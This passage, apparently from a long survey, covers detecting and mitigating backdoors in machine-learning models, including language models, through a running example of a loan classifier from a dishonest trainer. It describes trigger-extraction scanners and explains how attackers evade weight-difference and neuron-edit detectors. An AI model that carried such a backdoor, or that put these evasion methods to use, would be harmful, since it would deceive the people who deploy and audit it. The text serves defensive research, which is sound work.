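The theorem assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers. A bank that has only the finished model lacks such a set and may not be able to get one by inspecting the weights. A handful of triggers would reveal a condition like the toy backdoor's, but the bank has no practical way to find even one. Kaneko suggests that defenders can collect triggers by attacking their own models or investigating incidents.

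In part of the second experiment, the defender instead used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, ran them through the backdoored model and labelled them by its response. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly one more step of examples. With ten strings, most runs did not reach the target even with 10,000 examples. This method also requires the defender to recognise the malicious response, which is easy when it is a fixed hostile sentence but harder when it is an approved loan.

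Kaneko limits the result to reconstruction, so it does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. It also excludes attackers who optimise the training inputs themselves against a secret. Such inputs can carry information that the labels do not. Triggers collected later may lack that information, so rerunning the training on them may not reproduce the condition. No known poisoning attack gains cryptographic hardness this way, but nobody has proved it impossible.

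### What scanners can find

For ordinary backdoors in language models, a defender can sometimes extract triggers from the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a scanner that starts without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour it causes:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce memorised training examples, including the trigger.
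2. Collect strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Rank these strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its responses enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in a sample that small.

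The search is easier because inexact versions of the trigger can also activate these backdoors. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and they offer no formal guarantee. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

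It may also work less well when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test whether a defender who knows what behaviour to look for can recover the trigger. Gradient-based searches never found it, and instead returned strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. Testing about 24,000 tokens one by one identified the trigger in every model where the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among those tokens. This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger among many candidates,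 which is easier than coming up with it.

A defender who also has the original model can look for triggers in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared these changes with those in a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to score low on this measure, the method recovered no triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

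In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors planted by editing a few neurons directly, without poisoned data. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspected one language model at a time, with no original for comparison. Astra flagged 72.8 per cent of 114 edited models and one of 103 clean ones, and gave no verdict on any of the others. Opus flagged 56.1 per cent of the edited models and wrongly declared another 41.2 per cent clean.

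A simpler detector, based on five measurements of the weights, caught 91.4 per cent of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had such a backdoor, fewer than 1 in 100 of the models the detector flagged would have one. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on the kind of edit it had been trained to recognise. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

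### Why the theorems still hold

These successes are consistent with the undetectability theorems, because each theorem covers a particular way of making a model and the researchers tested their scanners on models made in other ways. The scanners look for side effects such as memorised examples or neurons with unusual weights. The random Fourier features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues uses no poisoned examples, and if its lattice assumption holds, no efficient scanner can detect it from the weights.

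Kaneko's theorem also does not guarantee that a scanner will find every poisoned backdoor. Khilar presents the 14 recoveries as an instance of Kaneko's result, but Khilar's defender starts without the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender has. The proof does not imply that poisoning must leave a visible trace in the weights.

To rely on Kaneko's theorem, the bank must also know what the attacker could have manipulated. The theorem applies if only the data supplier was dishonest and it did no more than choose labels. A dishonest Snoogle could have tampered with the weights or the random numbers, and inspecting the finished model might not reveal this.

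## Defences that do not look for the backdoor

In the toy example, the bank disarmed the backdoor by overwriting 128 bits that the honest classifier ignored. This was a mitigator, a procedure that turns a possibly backdoored model, or the model's answer on one input, into a safe one without deciding whether a backdoor is present. Other mitigators don't need ignored bits, but they require the task to meet other conditions, some of them much harder to satisfy.

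### Averaging over noisy copies

Suppose the model returns a score between −1 (refuse) and 1 (approve). Instead of scoring an application directly, the bank can make many copies of it, add random noise to every coordinate of each copy, and average the model's scores. This is randomised smoothing, which researchers had already tried against natural adversarial examples. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed how well it works against a malicious trainer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, they give two guarantees:

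- For two inputs a distance r apart, the averaged scores differ by at most e√2 · r/σ, or about 3.8r/σ.
- Averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the mean error, where d is the number of coordinates and L is the most that the true score can change per unit of distance.

The first guarantee requires only that the model's scores stay between −1 and 1. It holds because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so both averages come from nearly the same points. Calculating the overlap exactly lowers the constant from 3.8 to 0.8. The second guarantee assumes that the true scores change slowly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. The bank can avoid these assumptions by measuring the averaged model's accuracy on its own records. A thousand copies are enough to estimate an averaged score to within 0.1 about 99 per cent of the time, however many coordinates the input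 has.

Choosing σ is difficult because it has to be several times larger than the change the trigger makes, and that much noise can make the scores useless. In the random Fourier features backdoor, the key can have length 20 when inputs have 10,000 coordinates. To keep the scores of an application and its triggered version within ¼ of each other, the bank would need a σ of about 64, even with the better constant. That noise would move an application by about 6,400, and this network treats inputs more than ½ apart as unrelated. The averaged score would therefore be close to zero for every applicant.

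The bank can choose a larger σ if it knows how large the triggers are, but Snoogle can plant a backdoor with larger triggers if it knows σ. Even a signature backdoor can survive the noise if Snoogle uses an error-correcting code.

Smoothing can also fail when the attacker doesn't change the input at all. Suppose Snoogle wants one particular customer to get a loan. It can make the model approve every application in a wide region around that customer's. The model then approves nearly all the noisy copies, so averaging them still gives the wrong answer. Testing on held-out records won't reveal this, because even a wide region can contain almost none of them. For example, if applications are spread evenly over a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius contains only one application in 2¹⁰⁰.

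### A program that corrects itself

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far away from the input in question. They start from an idea that computer scientists developed in the 1980s. Take a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (dropping multiples of n), but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u and use the program three times:

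1. Compute x + u.
2. Compute y − u.
3. Add the two results.

With n = 100, x = 47, y = 85 and u = 30, the first two answers are 77 and 55, and the third is 32, the correct sum modulo 100. All three calls are right about 61 per cent of the time. For large n, repeating this 200 times with a fresh u and taking the majority answer brings the error rate below one in 1,000, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

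A backdoor's errors are not random, though. A saboteur who wanted 47 + 85 to come out wrong could corrupt every calculation that begins with 47. When n = 100, that is only 1 per cent of all calculations, but the first of the three calls would always fail. To resist a backdoor, a mitigator must choose its queries so that each one, on its own, is a typical input, whatever input the attacker has picked.

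### A canonical replacement

Many functions would be accurate enough for the bank. Snoogle's model is dangerous because Snoogle picked it from among them. The 2024 paper therefore defines a backdoor broadly, as any malicious way of selecting one function from all those with a low error rate, so securing the model means undoing that selection.

The defender first chooses a distribution of clean models, such as the one the bank's own honest training would produce. This distribution may depend on the true data but not on the suspect model. Under canonicalisation, a mitigator is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, its output is accurate and has almost the same distribution as a clean model. In the strongest form, the total variation distance between the two distributions is negligible, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which model the mitigator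 started from. A customer may still get a wrong answer, but Snoogle will have had practically no influence on it.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with random records, and the true labels to have a suitably simple form. Only the second condition is a security assumption. The guarantee does not depend on how Snoogle built the model or where it hid the backdoor, and the mitigator only needs to query the model.

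Unlike in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, nature sets the true labels here and the attacker may choose the input.

A mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since the bank could always discard Snoogle's. A global mitigator returns a whole clean model, while a local mitigator returns only the clean model's answer on one input, which can require far fewer resources.

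### Global mitigation with Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator works on inputs of n bits, written as +1 or −1, with all inputs equally likely. A parity is the product of any chosen set of these bits. Every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is the average of the function times its parity over all inputs.

For example, suppose the bank's true rule is to approve an application if at least two of three conditions hold. With +1 for "holds" and for "approve", the rule is

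½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in size. This rule has four coefficients of size ½ and the rest are zero, so it is ½-heavy.

The mitigator has three steps:

1. Query the suspect model to list every parity with a large coefficient. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this in polynomial time, without going through all 2ⁿ parities.
2. Estimate the coefficient of each listed parity again, from correctly labelled records that Snoogle did not supply.
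3. Add up the listed parities with their new coefficients. For a yes-or-no answer, take the sign of the sum.

An attacker can influence only the list, and cannot change it if the suspect model is accurate enough. In the example, the theorem allows the suspect model to be wrong on up to 0.17 per cent of inputs. Errors that rare can move any coefficient by at most a sixth, so the four real parities still have coefficients of at least ⅓ and every other parity has at most ⅙. A cut-off of around ¼ to ⅓ separates them, wherever Snoogle placed its errors. The new model depends only on this fixed list and the bank's own records, so the backdoor is gone.

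The suspect model is useful because the mitigator can query it, and queries can be much more powerful than random examples. Suppose the true rule depends on 10 unknown bits out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those 10 bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn rules of this kind, which depend on log n out of n bits, from random examples alone. The mitigator can learn them in polynomial time by querying a nearly correct model.

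However, the accuracy condition becomes very strict. A rule on 10 bits can have coefficients as small as 1/512, and the theorem then allows the suspect model only about one error in 38 million inputs. The bank would need tens of millions of labelled records to check this. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable with this method, because if the true function has two coefficients of size τ, an attacker who is allowed a mean squared error of τ² can delete either one, and the final model would then show which one the attacker deleted.

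### Local mitigation for nearly linear labels

The local mitigators deal with models that return a number, such as a credit score. The inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The true scores are close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. To score an input x\*, which the attacker may have chosen, the basic mitigator works as follows:

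1. Draw a random input x from the region.
2. Follow the straight line from x\* through x to the edge of the region, and pick a second point x′ on it.
3. Discard the pair if the two points are too close together. Otherwise, query the model at both.
4. Extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\* and record its value there.
5. Repeat with fresh points and take the median of the recorded values.

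In the second step, the mitigator picks the distance r between x′ and x\* with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, which strongly favours the far end of the line. Then x′, taken by itself, is as random an input as x, so the model is usually right at both. A minority of estimates still use corrupted inputs, but taking the median keeps them from spoiling the result. Picking x′ evenly along the line would instead put it within half the line's length of x\* half the time. Hardly any inputs in a high-dimensional region lie that close to a given point, so Snoogle could corrupt them all without losing accuracy.

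The number of queries does not depend on n. The proof uses 320s repetitions for a failure probability of at most 4e⁻ˢ, so with s = 10, at most 6,400 queries keep that probability below one in 5,000. The basic mitigator needs no labelled records, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number proportional to n.

However, this method magnifies small errors by a factor of order n, because x and x′ usually lie close together and far from x\*. Suppose n = 100 and the two points are at distances 0.995 and 0.985 from x\*, where the true scores are 0.499 and 0.497. The line through these scores gives 0.300 at x\*. If the model's answer at either point is off by 0.001, the result is off by about 0.1. For final scores accurate to within δ, the theorem requires both the true linear function and the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the actual labels on at least 99 per cent of inputs.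 For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this tolerance is 0.00005.

The attacker can still control the answer completely within the margin of ±δ. If the bank approves every score above a fixed threshold, Snoogle could decide the borderline cases. Rounding the scores to a coarse grid with a random offset limits this control. With a grid spacing of 10δ, the attacker can affect the rounded score at most about a tenth of the time, but the score may be off by up to 11δ.

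An improved version uses some labelled records and assumes that the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. The bank compares the model's answers with the true labels to estimate the systematic error the attacker introduced, and subtracts it. It then divides the corrected estimates into groups, takes the median of each group and averages the medians. The final score is unbiased, so the attacker cannot push a chosen customer's score up or down on average. With about √n · ln n labelled records and twice as many queries, an initial error of δ/n grows only to δ/n^(1/10), if n is large enough.

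"Large enough" is a serious restriction. The constants in the published proof require about 48 million labelled records to keep the error within δ with 99 per cent probability. A bank with that many records could fit an ordinary linear model instead, unless the model had tens of millions of coordinates. Better constants may be possible, but so far the improvement is mainly theoretical.

The same approach works when the true scores follow a polynomial of degree d, such as one with squares and products of coordinates (d = 2). The mitigator picks d + 1 points on each line, fits a polynomial through the answers and evaluates it at x\*. This takes s(d + 1) queries, but errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)ᵈ, which is about 4 billion for n = 100 and d = 2.

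### Why the truth has to be simple

Some of this error growth is unavoidable. For example, the true score in 10,000 dimensions could be zero everywhere, or it could be the degree-4 polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre of the ball. The polynomial equals 1 at the centre but is below 1/10,000 on all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of the ball, because nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. If the model returns zero everywhere, a mitigator that can only query the model cannot tell whether the true score at the centre is 0 or 1. More generally, the 2024 paper proves that if the mitigator is to recover the true polynomial, errors must grow by a factor of n raised to a power proportional to d.

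Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that, if a method must work for every distribution of inputs, queries are hardly more useful than random examples. A mitigator that worked for all distributions would therefore take about as much work as learning from scratch, even if the suspect model had been honestly trained. This is why the constructions above fix the distribution of inputs.

A mitigator has to infer the right answer at x\* from answers elsewhere, which is possible only if the true labels at different inputs are related in a known way. Suppose instead that each input's true label were set by an independent coin toss. A query to the suspect model would then give information only about the input queried, and the bank could learn as much from a similar number of random records.

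Loan repayments probably don't follow a linear rule to four decimal places, and nobody knows an algebraic rule of this kind for photographs. Some assumptions can be tested, such as whether labels are close to linear, but the guarantee does not hold if the bank wrongly assumes a simple form. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real data have suitable structure, and whether a mitigator that reads the weights could do better than one that only queries the model.

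### Proving how the model was made

The bank can demand evidence of the model's provenance instead of repairing the finished model. Provenance is the record of the data, code, random numbers and later edits that produced the model. The main tool is a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. A trainer who did so can convince the bank, and one who ran anything else will almost certainly fail. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training.

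The proof must also cover the random numbers, since a trainer can plant the random Fourier features backdoor while using the correct code and data. The 2022 paper lists three ways to do this. The bank can supply the numbers itself, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly.

Joint coin-flipping works even if most of the servers are dishonest. Each server first publishes a commitment to a secret random string, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are published, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings has a 1. For example, 1011 and 0110 combine to give 1101. One honest server with a truly random string is enough to make the result random, because the others had to choose their strings without seeing that server's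 string.

A valid proof with fair random numbers rules out any backdoor that requires the trainer to depart from the procedure. It does not show that the data was clean. If a dishonest supplier labelled some of the records, the trainer can still honestly prove that it trained on them. The proof also does not remove natural adversarial examples.

### What proofs of training cost

A trainer may want to keep its weights and data private, so most research concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal neither. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that, until very recently, researchers considered such proofs impractical for training large networks. Most early work covered only simple models such as decision trees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is harder than proving a single answer because training takes a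 long time, uses random numbers and builds each step on the last.

To make a proof, the trainer commits to the data and weights and rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums of products. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial consistent with its earlier answers. A false sum would almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

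Verifying the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value and cannot use the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI chips provide. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

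The table combines figures from their review and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are not directly comparable.

| System | What the trainer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
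| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Language model, size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on 2 to 4 processors |
| VeriDP | One example's share of a privacy-protecting training step | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 104 days. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as the step takes to run, and proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. That might be acceptable for a valuable model. But VeriLoRA and VFT cover a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original model fixed. A proof that the trainer made these additions correctly does not rule out a backdoor in the original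 model.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. In their system, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scores on them. The work needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took, and the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the texts. The system was designed to check claims about performance and gives little protection against backdoors. It is in effect a trustworthy version of the bank's held-out test, which a model with a signature backdoor passes as easily as one without.

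Other methods are cheaper but require more trust. Xia and colleagues describe several:

- Special hardware can certify which program it ran, if the client trusts the chip's maker.
- Several providers can repeat the same training and settle any disagreement before a referee, if at least one of them is honest.
- The trainer can save the weights at regular intervals, and the client can replay selected stretches of the training.

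Replaying gives only a statistical guarantee. If Snoogle tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the bank replays 50 at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of picking the tampered one.

### Comparing weights with a trusted original

Many organisations download models that others have published and worry that someone altered them on the way. If they have a trusted copy of the original, they can compare the two sets of weights directly. If the weights match exactly, nobody has changed them, and no cryptographic trick can hide a difference.

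Microsoft's security team recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared original before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. The comparison is harder to interpret when someone has fine-tuned the model legitimately, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. The backdoors that Zeng and colleagues planted by hand instead involve large changes to fewer than ten neurons, but an attacker who knows about this difference can spread the changes out. In Khilar's experiments, retrained backdoors escaped a comparison of this type, which suggests that a fixed test for suspicious differences will not be enough.

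Comparing a model with its original works only if the original is also trustworthy. The comparison reveals later edits, but a backdoor that the first trainer planted is present in both copies. If Snoogle drew the random Fourier feature weights from its distorted distribution at the start, there is no clean version of that network to compare against.

Microsoft also advises limiting the damage a triggered model can do. An AI agent should have only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated environment, and get a person's approval before high-impact actions. The bank could similarly require a loan officer to review every large loan. These measures work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor, but they do not make its answers safer.

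### When the provider also supplies the method

The bank hired Snoogle partly because it didn't know how to train a classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training covers only clients who already know which algorithm they want and are buying computing power. They say the problem is considerably harder when the provider supplies the expertise, and they leave that case to future work.

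A proof of training shows that the trainer followed a specification. If Snoogle writes the specification, it can put the backdoor there. The specification might include a fixed first layer that supposedly works well for financial data, with weights that Snoogle drew from the distorted distribution. Even if the bank supplied fair random numbers for everything else, Snoogle could give a valid proof that it followed the specification. The bank would also have no trusted original to compare with the finished model, because the first layer in the specification would have the same distorted weights.

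The bank would have to judge the recipe itself. Zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the algorithm, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out, so the bank or an outside expert could read it. But if the recipe contains unexplained numbers, distinguishing honestly chosen ones from Snoogle's may be as hard as the lattice problems behind the backdoor. The expert could insist on replacing them with fresh random numbers, but would then be supplying part of the method. A provider whose main asset is a secret training method may also refuse to disclose it.

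The mitigators that assume the true labels are simple avoid this difficulty, because they assume nothing about how the model was produced. But the bank must know enough about its data to justify the assumption about the labels, and it may lack that expertise too.

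## Can the structure of a system show that an input is an intrusion?

The mitigators and provenance checks all relied on something beyond the model and the input, such as fresh random numbers, a trusted original or an assumption about the true labels. A structural test would use only the current classifier and the application itself. If such a test worked, the bank could tell intrusions from ordinary applications without knowing who built the classifier or what anyone wanted from it.

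### A boundary defined by information flow

In AI safety research, Andrew Critch (2022) tries to define boundaries without relying on preferences. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, he treats boundaries such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders as "more fundamental than preferences", and he wants AI systems to respect them. He argues that observers can often agree on a boundary by counting the bits of information that cross it, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour.

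The formal definition is in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022). It describes the world as a series of complete states, each depending only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts:

- **V**, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- **A**, the active boundary, consists of features that the inside mainly controls, such as actions.
- **P**, the passive boundary, consists of features that the environment mainly controls, such as perceptions.
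- **E**, the environment, is everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, V and E influence each other only through A and P. Statisticians call such a separating layer a Markov blanket. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* builds the idea from two chains of events, one in which a person's state shapes their next state and one in which the environment's state shapes its next state. The blanket lies between them.

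Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for different moments, for example by taking their average or maximum. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Infiltration is therefore how much the environment helps to predict the system's next inner state and action, beyond what can be predicted from the system's present state and perceptions. Exfiltration, the outward leak, has the same formula with Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)) in place of the term above.

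Suppose a hacker tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, flips a bit stored inside the system. If nothing in the system's perceptions reveals the toss, infiltration at that moment is 1 bit. Over 1,000 moments with no other leak, the maximum infiltration at any moment is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits.

Scott Garrabrant, commenting on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, agreed that a boundary separates an agent's inside from its environment. But he doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs to either A or P, because some features may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side has more control over it, using the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing credit.

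The choice of φ is a more serious difficulty. If φ contains only a single pattern drifting through an otherwise empty world, almost any division of that world into four parts leaks very little, so almost any division counts as a boundary under this measure. To avoid this, someone must choose which disturbances the histories include, and different observers may choose differently.

### Measuring a trigger

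Critch's infiltration measure applies to anything that divides into the four parts, although he did not propose it as a backdoor detector. A loan classifier is not a living system by his definition, because it does not act to keep its own boundary intact, but it is easy to divide. V holds the weights and intermediate results, P holds the application, and A is the answer. E is everything else, including the customer, Snoogle and the backdoor key.

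The classifier calculates its answer from the weights and the application alone. Anyone who knows V and P can therefore work out the next V and A exactly, and also knowing E would not improve the prediction. Infiltration is 0 bits for both honest and backdoored classifiers, whether or not the application is a trigger. This holds for every φ, so the choice of histories doesn't matter here.

Replacing the statistics with experiments wouldn't help. If we hold the application fixed and change anything else outside the classifier, the classifier's answer stays the same. The trigger changes the answer, but it acts through P, as every application does.

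Infiltration is very large when Snoogle plants the backdoor by writing the weights into V, but it is also very large when an honest trainer writes them. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take in up to 32 million bits, while the toy backdoor's key is only 128 bits. If we draw the boundary around the bank instead of the classifier, infiltration is zero again, because the model arrives through the bank's normal delivery channel.

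The result changes if we draw the boundary inside the network. In the classifier with a signature backdoor, we can treat the honest part as the system and Snoogle's verification routine as part of the environment. The routine then affects the answer from outside, so infiltration rises above zero, provided that φ includes triggers and allows for the different keys Snoogle might have picked. But the bank would have to know which part to exclude. It could just as well treat the routine as the system and the honest classifier as part of the environment. The random Fourier features backdoor has no separate part to exclude, because the same units process triggers and honest applications.

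### Crossings that are not violations

Critch does not regard every boundary crossing as a violation. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. Each has a decision rule, which describes how its present state and perceptions lead to its next state and action. If Bailey's own rule leads it to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

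By this standard, a trigger does not violate the backdoored classifier's boundary. The rule that perfectly describes the classifier includes the signature check, so approving a signed application follows the rule. Processing the trigger also leaves the classifier unchanged. The bank may object that the check was never really part of the classifier's rule, but it can't establish this from the weights.

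Another of Critch's examples comes closer to showing what is wrong with a trigger. An electrician repairing a thermostat hacks it to send emails from the homeowner's account. The electrician directly touches only electrical equipment, which the homeowner allowed, but uses it for something outside the purpose of the visit. Snoogle's customers similarly use the application form for something the bank never agreed to.

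The example depends on the homeowner's consent, though. If the homeowner had asked for a thermostat that sends emails, the same wiring and messages would be fine. Critch hopes that a theory of natural boundaries will help define what a worker, or an AI system, may do in a given job, but we cannot learn the purpose of the job from counting bits alone.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard a calculation is. In the toy signature scheme with the primes 53 and 61, the verification key (3,233, 17) leaves no uncertainty about the signing key, because anyone who factors 3,233 can calculate it. Someone with unlimited time could do the same with a 617-digit key. Once the bank has the weights, it therefore has all the information needed to sign applications, but only Snoogle can sign them in a reasonable time.

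A measure that counted only information a feasible calculation can extract might detect this advantage, so the failure of Critch's formula doesn't show that every structural test must fail.

### A limit on every feasible structural test

A more general argument comes from combining the undetectability theorems with the definition of a structural test. None of the papers discussed here makes this argument. It shows that the following four statements cannot all be true:

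1. The test receives only a system and an input. It may run the system on other inputs and use random numbers.
2. The test runs in polynomial time.
3. There are honest cases and trigger cases, each consisting of a system and an input, that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart with more than a negligible advantage.
4. The test calls nearly all of these trigger cases intrusions and nearly all of these honest cases ordinary intake.

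A test that flagged 99 per cent of the trigger inputs and 1 per cent of the honest inputs would have an advantage of 0.98, which the third statement rules out. A test that flags 99 per cent of the trigger inputs must therefore also flag very nearly 99 per cent of the honest ones.

The first statement defines a structural test, and the second makes the test usable. Christiano and colleagues proved the third for obfuscated circuits with one altered answer, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. So under those assumptions, no feasible structural test can satisfy the fourth statement for every system.

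Their theorem is essential here because most of the others cover only the system, not its inputs. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues for random Fourier features and by Kalavasis and colleagues for obfuscated classifiers both concern a tester who has the network but no trigger. They rule out a feasible test of whether the model has a backdoor, but not a test of whether a given input is a trigger, and in both cases simple tests may work. The key that flips random Fourier features can push an application far outside the usual range. In the plainest version of the obfuscated classifier, changing one bit of the hidden signature switches the backdoor off, so an answer reversed by the trigger changes back.

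The argument about triggers therefore depends on one theorem, which concerns functions whose outputs look random. The theorem rules out a test that works for all systems, but a test could still work for the kind of classifier the bank would buy.

### What is there to find?

The constructions differ in how much evidence of the backdoor they leave in the model. The table separates what an inspector could find with unlimited time from what one could feasibly find.

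| Construction | Mark that unlimited time would reveal | Can a feasible inspection of the model find it? | Can a feasible test recognise a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check with open weights | The verification routine | Yes, unless the trainer disguises it | Yes, by running the routine |
| Random Fourier features | A direction that gives near-half-integers with every list of weights | No, if lattice problems are hard | Often, from the size of the change |
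| Obfuscated classifier | The hidden rule and a seed that satisfies it | No, if iO and one-way functions exist and honest models are obfuscated too | Usually, in the plainest version |
| Circuit with one altered answer | A key that explains every answer but one | No, if iO and one-way functions exist | No, under the same assumptions |
| Planted compressing layer | Almost nothing | Barely, with an advantage of about 0.06 in the earlier example | Yes, from both colliding inputs, but the theorem does not cover one alone |
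| Symmetry example | Nothing | No | No |

An inspector can read the mark left by a signature check. The random Fourier features network, the obfuscated classifier and the altered circuit also contain a mark, but finding it would take too long. With unlimited time, an inspector could try all 2ⁿ possible keys for the altered circuit and would almost certainly find one that predicts every answer except the one at the trigger.

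The planted compressing layer shows hardly any sign of tampering, because an honestly built layer has the same weakness. The main difference is that Snoogle knows how to exploit the weakness in the planted layer.

In the symmetry example, where the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function, honest and backdoored pairs have the same distribution. Even a test with unlimited time could not tell them apart, so the argument no longer depends on the second statement.

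### Could a definition be right even if nobody can check it?

A structural definition of intrusion could be correct even if no feasible test can apply it, since mathematicians often define things that nobody can feasibly compute. For the altered circuit, we could define the intrusion as the one input where the circuit's output differs from that of the pseudorandom function it matches everywhere else. This definition uses only the system and the input, and it correctly identifies the trigger.

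But such a definition would be of little use for Critch's purposes, because he expects boundaries to play a special role in bargaining and social contracts on the grounds that different parties can observe them. If neither Snoogle's customers nor the bank can find the mark of an intrusion, they would struggle to use it to settle a dispute. The reply also fails for the symmetry example, where the structure contains nothing for a definition to identify.

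Another objection is that nobody trains networks that look like obfuscated circuits, and Christiano and colleagues agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated informally, meaning that researchers would struggle to reverse-engineer it. A structural test might therefore work well on ordinary networks and still give the bank no guarantee against Snoogle, which can choose a network that defeats the test.

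The bank could refuse every model it cannot understand. This policy is consistent with the argument because it excludes honest and backdoored circuits alike. It protects the bank without identifying any intrusion.

### Classes of functions that people can learn

The third statement is false for the function classes that Christiano and colleagues showed how to defend efficiently, such as learnable classes and small decision trees. In these classes, the attack leaves evidence that the defender can feasibly detect.

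However, these defences don't rely on structure alone. The learning defence draws typical inputs and labels them with the delivered function, but the function doesn't reveal which inputs are typical. For example, a loan classifier can score any application without containing a description of the bank's usual applicants. The check on decision trees draws no examples, but its cut-off depends on knowing that all inputs are equally likely.

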